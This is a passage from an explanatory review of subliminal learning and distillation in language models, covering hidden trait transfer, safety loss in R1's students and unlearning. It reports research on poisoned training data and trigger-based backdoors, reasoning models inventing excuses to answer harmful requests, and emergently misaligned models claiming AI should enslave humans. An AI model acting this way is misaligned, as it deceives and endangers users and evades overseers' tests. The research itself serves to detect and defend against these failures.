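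They could also read the preference from the students' weights. Their method measures how strongly the changes from fine-tuning push the model towards its own representation of each of 12,688 English words. The teacher's favourite ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. Five of the six exceptions were students whose teachers preferred cats, and for these "kitten" ranked first. In a variant of the test, "disgusting" ranked first for all 19 students whose teachers hated an animal or colour. The weights therefore contained some trace of the teacher's attitude, even though the cat students' answers often didn't show it.

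### Which traits transfer

If the steering account is right, researchers can identify some traits that won't transfer before they train a student. A student that learns a trait's vector shouldn't acquire the trait if the vector doesn't change the original model's preferences. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. They steered Qwen towards each animal and separately trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred it. When steering had a strong effect, the preference generally transferred well, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the students' preference for them didn't appear after two passes through the training data. It did appear after ten.

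Students also learned random vectors, which had no recognisable meaning and produced no recognisable trait. Vectors for speaking like a pirate or Shakespeare did change how students wrote. An earlier experiment prompted the teacher to act like a pirate. When asked to introduce itself at a party, a student trained only on that teacher's numbers called itself "Captain Jack Blackbeard".

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may matter too. Unlike plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each weight's updates by the typical size of its gradients. In tests by Blank and colleagues, students trained with SGD predicted the numbers about as well as those trained with Adam but didn't acquire the preference. The researchers found that the training data pushes the student towards the teacher's vector weakly but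 consistently. Under SGD, a few weights with very large gradients outweigh that push.

Nief and colleagues found instead that SGD produced about as much transfer as Adam. Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result using the same settings. SGD also works in the digit experiment, so subliminal learning doesn't always require Adam, and some language models may not require it either.

### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

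Nief and colleagues, also writing in June 2026, reached the more sceptical conclusion that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. The small addition that LoRA learns for a frozen table of weights W is the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

new W = W + (α / r) · B · A

The rank r is both the number of columns in B and the number of rows in A, and α controls the size of the addition. For a table with 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust 12.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 learns about 57,000.

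The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B students at ranks from 1 to 512. They also varied the system prompt, which by default tells Qwen its name and maker. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves after students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for wolves. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
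|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

When training and testing both used the default Qwen prompt, the rate peaked at 50.4% at rank 32. It fell to 10.3% at rank 512, and full fine-tuning produced no transfer. When the training and test prompts differed, rank made little difference. The rates of 11% to 20% in two of those rows probably come from the test prompt's effect on Qwen's answers rather than from anything the student learned from the teacher.

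The best rank varied with the animal and the prompt. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at much higher ranks, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. Other settings also matter. For students of cat-loving teachers, all based on Qwen2.5-7B, Nief and colleagues report a peak of 39%, Blank and colleagues 68% and Li and colleagues 91%.

The peak may occur because a student with very few trainable weights can't learn the teacher's number patterns well enough, while one with very many can learn them directly without adopting the preference. At intermediate ranks, adopting the preference may be the easiest way to predict the numbers. Nief and colleagues suggest something similar but haven't established why only some students adopt the preference.

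The researchers have better evidence about the prompt's effect. Every training example started with the same words, and the student seems to have tied the preference to them. When the researchers applied the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the preference remained. When they applied it everywhere except at that word, the preference largely disappeared. Some students acquired a preference even with an empty system prompt. For them, the markers that the software puts around each message played the same role, and the preference vanished when the researchers trained and tested without those markers.

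### How far the LoRA results reach

These findings limit the scope of the steering account more than they contradict it. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of animal preferences under full fine-tuning in any of the three models tested. Nief and colleagues found that, at ranks below 64, a single direction in the LoRA addition was enough to reproduce most of the preference. A learned steering vector would look roughly like this. The two studies mainly describe different parts of the process. The steering vector explains what the student learns, while the rank and the prompt help determine whether the student learns the vector and when it uses it.

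The digit experiment shows that subliminal learning in general can't be an artefact of LoRA, because all the students' weights were trained in the ordinary way. The experiment doesn't fit the steering account either. Blank and colleagues trained only a digit student's biases, which are the constants that a network adds at each layer and the nearest equivalent to a steering vector. The student's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. The shared-start result applies to both kinds of model, but how the trait passes to the student after the first step seems to depend on the network.

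Even in language models, the effect can persist without LoRA. Amjith and colleagues fully fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for cats, then used them to interpret prompts for an image generator. With the prompt "My favorite animal", the share of pictures showing cats rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 10 for LoRA students. In text, the probability of the teacher's favourite rose to about 48 times its original value on average in students trained with LoRA at rank 8, and to about 31 times at rank 256. Nief and colleagues instead counted sampled answers, and a preference can become much more probable without becoming the usual answer. Amjith and colleagues also used a different model and ten times as many training examples, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

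The original results with GPT-4.1 don't show whether the effect depends on LoRA, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how its discontinued fine-tuning service worked. The results are strong evidence against the sceptical account if the service changed all the weights, but they fit that account if it used LoRA. Commercial fine-tuning services commonly use LoRA, so even an effect that depended on it could matter in practice.

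### When the signal is there but the student misses it

Training data can contain a trait even if the student fails to learn it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the teacher's prompt without training a student. They prove that, averaged over all the answers a teacher might give, no prompt predicts those answers better than the teacher's own. A prompt that predicts the training data well should therefore resemble the teacher's.

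Their method replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them to predict the data while the model's weights stay fixed. It then asks the model to put this artificial prompt into words, and searches sentence by sentence for the wording that best predicts the data. For Qwen teachers with four different favourite animals, 18 of 20 searches produced a prompt naming the right animal. A prompt recovered from the cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats", although the data contained only numbers.

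The method also recovered traits from numbers generated by Llama teachers, even though students trained on those numbers had hardly changed. Hu and colleagues therefore suspected that standard LoRA training makes it hard for a student to learn something that works like a prompt. They separately tried adding 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and testing, and training only the embedding matrix, the table that converts each token into a vector. Each change generally strengthened the transfer and produced it in Llama models that had previously shown little or none.

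LoRA isn't necessary for a language model to acquire a hidden preference, because the model can also acquire one when its embedding matrix is trained without LoRA. The results also fit the finding by Nief and colleagues that the preference takes hold at tokens that appear in both training and testing. Extra tokens give the student more places to store the preference, and training the embeddings changes how the student represents the tokens.

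### Why different models usually miss the trait

Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher in the unrelated OLMo family, and OLMo students on numbers from a Qwen teacher. The teachers' preferences for cats, dogs or tigers didn't clearly transfer. Preferences didn't always transfer within a family either. The next table shows how often Qwen2.5 models of different sizes named cats before and after training on numbers from a 7-billion-parameter teacher that preferred cats.

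| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| 7B, the same model as the teacher | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| 14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Qwen and OLMo can both represent a love of cats, but this preference has different side effects on the numbers each model generates. Blank and colleagues tested this with ten animals and emotions. Steering Qwen towards a trait made it better at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with that trait, but steering OLMo towards the same trait made it worse at predicting them. Adopting the trait therefore doesn't help an OLMo student predict Qwen's numbers, so training doesn't push the student towards it.

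Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, one of them trained to reason, were more compatible. Steering either version towards a trait helped it predict the other's numbers, though not as much as it helped it predict its own. So some further training doesn't necessarily destroy the shared structure, which fits the idea that teacher and student need similar starting weights rather than identical ones.

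The rule has exceptions. Hu and colleagues note that traits can pass between different models when the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

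## What happens to safety training and misalignment in distillation?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help stealing credit card details. A student can lose this training because fine-tuning, even on harmless data, tends to weaken what a model learned earlier. The student can also pick up bad behaviour from its teacher, either from the overt content of the teacher's text or through subliminal learning.

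### R1's students before and after distillation

DeepSeek's final round of reinforcement learning for R1 used a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek does not document any such training for R1's student models.

The 70-billion-parameter student gives the fairest comparison because it started from Llama 3.3, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the student, Llama 3.3 and R1 in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests.

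| Type of request | Llama 3.3 70B | 70B student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misusing a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Targeted phishing | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student did worse than Llama 3.3 on all four tests, though Llama 3.3 was not very safe either. OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 70 and 95. The student was also slightly better at phishing, averaging 1.96 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 1.61 for Llama 3.3.

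Tests in Chinese gave a less clear result. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared all six students with the Instruct versions of the models they were based on, then fine-tuned the students on about 50,000 samples that mixed safety examples with reasoning. The table gives average percentages for risky questions.

| Response | Instruct models | R1's students | Students after safety training |
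|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 60.7 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Responds responsibly | 55.6 | 50.7 | 65.9 |
| Gives a harmful answer | 5.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

Refusals fell slightly after distillation, but so did harmful answers. The 70B student, however, refused more often than Llama 3.3 (55.1% compared with 52.5%) and gave half as many harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that R1's data improved the model's Chinese, which may have helped it recognise risky questions.

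Some other kinds of behaviour improved and others got worse. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled models with Instruct models on six aspects of trustworthiness. The distilled models leaked private data less often and were only slightly more toxic. But they gave stereotyped answers to 10.5% of neutral prompts, compared with 4.9% for the Instruct models, and declined to judge 32% of simple ethical questions, compared with 0.5%. Kini and colleagues put models such as s1.1 in a separate category, although s1.1 also learned from R1's traces. Those models did much worse, with more than twice the toxicity of the Instruct models.

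Comparing distilled students with Instruct models can overstate how much safe behavior distillation removes. DeepSeek started the five smaller students from models without the Instruct versions' refusal training, so these students may lack safe behaviors that they were never trained to have.

### How reasoning training weakens refusals

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested reasoning models from several families, including models distilled from R1, on 313 harmful requests. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, while the models they were built from did so less than 5% of the time. The threshold for harm was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

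The models could still recognise the harmful requests, correctly classifying 95% to 99% of them as unsafe when asked. But their reasoning often included a made-up excuse for helping, for example that someone asking how to steal card details might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. Such excuses appeared in the reasoning for 20% to 60% of the harmful requests that succeeded.

The students don't seem to have copied these excuses from their teachers. Yong and Bach found none of the most common phrases, such as "maybe the user", in s1.1's 1,000 training examples. Models trained only with reinforcement learning also made similar excuses. Internal measurements on the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 suggest that reasoning training increased its general tendency to comply, and that each excuse then lowered its internal estimate of how harmful the request was.

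A small amount of safety data largely fixed the problem. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to s1.1's training data, the 7B model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. But the quality of the examples matters. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students trained on R1's safe answers still produced harmful ones, because R1's reasoning often ignored the danger or added harmful details. Removing every sample with a risky pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data.

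### Separating fine-tuning from the teacher

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small Instruct models on harmless instructions and answers. One copy of each model learned only from the answers, while another also learned from the output probabilities of a larger, ordinary model in the same family. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

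| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

In three of the six comparisons, fine-tuning alone did slightly more damage than distillation. In the other three, distillation did at least twice as much damage as fine-tuning alone, even though the teachers had normal safety training. When the researchers left out of the training text the markers that normally separate the user's and assistant's messages, the distilled Gemma model's rate on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2%, but the model improved less at following instructions.

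To isolate the teacher's effect, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, trained two students that differed only in their teacher. They weakened a teacher's refusals by subtracting a steering vector from its activations, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the steered teacher's answers to harmless prompts. A control student learned from the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model fulfilled.

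| Model | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B teacher | 1 | 45 | 97 |
| Its student | 2 | 5 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B teacher | 4 | 59 | 92 |
| Its student | 6 | 25 | 60 |

Fine-tuning alone did almost no damage to safety here, since the control students fulfilled only one or two more requests than their teachers. They were trained on answers much like their own, which probably required little change. Nearly all the remaining damage came from the compromised teacher. With strong steering, Qwen's student inherited 61% of its teacher's decline in safety, and Llama's student inherited 32%.

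It is less certain that this transfer was subliminal. A teacher that rarely refuses may also give fewer warnings in its answers to harmless questions, and a student could learn this directly from the text. König and colleagues also didn't test a random steering vector, which would have shown whether any disturbance to the teacher has a similar effect.

Even a fairly safe teacher can make a student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to make them safer, but they became less safe. Attempts to bypass o1-mini's safeguards succeeded only 3.1% of the time. The paper suggests that distillation amplified these small flaws, but ordinary damage from fine-tuning could also explain the result.

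The distillation method also matters. According to *aiXamine* (2026), R1 distillation made Qwen2.5-14B much worse at handling deliberately misleading inputs, while another developer's method made it better. The second method also changed the model's internal representations much less.

An unsuitable training objective can make a student refuse too often. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B on-policy. The teacher refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests, but one student refused nearly all of them. Its objective scored each token partly by how well the two models agreed on all the tokens after it. Refusals tend to follow a formula, so the models probably agreed more once a refusal had begun. Scoring each token separately avoided the problem. In *SafeSteer* (2026), on-policy distillation made students safer without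 making them refuse harmless requests, even though the teacher refused nearly everything.

### Distillation after unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Current methods mostly suppress the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning can bring it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that a student starting from random weights can learn such a model's behaviour without the suppressed knowledge.

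The researchers first trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, using Korean as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a second experiment, the model had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. They suppressed the unwanted skill with each of three standard methods. One of these trains the model to assign equal probability to every token when it reads Korean.

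The researchers then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialised student with the same architecture, using forward KL. To look for hidden knowledge, they fine-tuned the models on the unwanted subject for up to 500 steps at several learning rates, and judged each model by its fastest recovery. The suppressed models recovered quickly, but their students took much longer, some nearly as long as a model never trained on the subject.

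In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to copy a model that knew only English, until their outputs were almost identical. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than a randomly initialised student trained on the same outputs, so its weights had kept knowledge that its outputs no longer showed.

This fits with subliminal learning, where a student can pick up its teacher's hidden traits through imitation because both started from the same weights. A student that starts from fresh weights learns only what the teacher's outputs reveal. Those outputs can still reveal a great deal, as Hinton's missing-digit experiment showed, so unlearning must thoroughly suppress the unwanted knowledge in them before distillation begins. In the arithmetic experiment, distillation helped less after an unlearning method that suppressed this knowledge poorly.

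The main drawback is the cost of training a new model from scratch. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, called UNDO, partly damages the suppressed model's weights and uses distillation to repair them:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · random noise

A higher α removes more of the old weights, which makes the unwanted knowledge harder to recover but means the repair requires more computing. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining required. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

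The results were weaker on a more realistic test, in which the researchers tried to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Google's Gemma 2 2B. The method made the knowledge harder to recover but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining did.

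The approach is most useful to companies that already distil models during initial training. It wouldn't remove dangerous knowledge from students like those distilled from R1, which were pretrained before distillation and may have learned it from the web.

### Emergent misalignment

A model can also become broadly misaligned by learning from examples that a reader could recognise as harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. These answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

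When the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same kind of code produced almost no misalignment. From the examples without that request, the model seems to have learned that it was the kind of assistant that secretly harms its users, and then behaved that way on other subjects.

A student could become misaligned in this way if its teacher wrote flawed code or bad medical advice. They wouldn't need to share starting weights, because any student that understands the text can learn from its meaning. Subliminal learning doesn't depend on the text's meaning, but it usually depends on shared starting weights. One effect can also follow the other, as happened with Askin and colleagues' teacher and its students.

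### What a developer can check

Filtering works best against openly harmful data, because a reviewer or another model can look for security flaws or bad advice. It is much less reliable against subliminal learning, which still occurred in GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after the data was filtered, and it can't remove a trait that passes only through the teacher's probabilities.

Choosing a student from a different model family than the teacher prevents most of the known hidden transfer, as experiments with Qwen and OLMo models showed. But it doesn't protect the student from openly harmful text or from the general effects of fine-tuning. For example, R1's 70B student lost refusals even though it came from a different family.

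There are also hidden effects that do cross families. Hu and colleagues, whose method recovers a teacher's prompt from its data, also studied pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. They gave each pair a score:

score = [log p(better | trait) − log p(worse | trait)] − [log p(better) − log p(worse)]

Here p is the probability the teacher gives to an answer, with or without a prompt describing the trait. A high score means the trait prompt makes the teacher favour the better answer more strongly. The researchers used the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 as the teacher and selected 25,000 of 740,000 existing pairs, which contained no answers written by the teacher. Training on the selected pairs made Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and other models more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the prompt.

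Their text-optimisation method, published in September 2026, can help a developer find such a trait before training the student. On Qwen's number data, it usually named the teacher's favourite animal, while seven other kinds of prompt search never did. On the selected preference data, the researchers tried three searches with each of five models. For almost every model, at least one search produced a prompt that usually let another AI model identify the trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost always produced generic prompts.

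The method also worked when ordinary data was mixed in. But all the tests used data that the researchers had deliberately given a trait, and a mild, accidental trait may be much harder to find. The recovered prompts can also contain invented details. One correctly described flattery but added a warning about carbohydrates. A suspicious prompt is therefore a good reason to test the student, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong with it.

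Developers can detect harm from any of these causes by comparing the finished student with its starting model and, ideally, with a student of a normal teacher. König and colleagues needed only 100 harmful requests to see that Qwen's student had become unsafe. But the student of the moderately steered Llama teacher fulfilled five requests and the control fulfilled two, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers should also read the student's reasoning, since Zhou and colleagues found that the reasoning of R1 and its 70B student was less safe than their final answers on most tests.

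Testing only whether a model refuses harmful requests can miss misalignment. Betley and colleagues' misaligned GPT-4o still usually refused directly harmful requests, and its misalignment showed up mainly in its answers to open questions. They also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, which ordinary tests would miss. Reading traits from a student's weight changes, as Amjith and colleagues did with Qwen3-VL-8B, might reveal problems that a developer wouldn't think to test for, but their experiments covered simple preferences, not hidden triggers.
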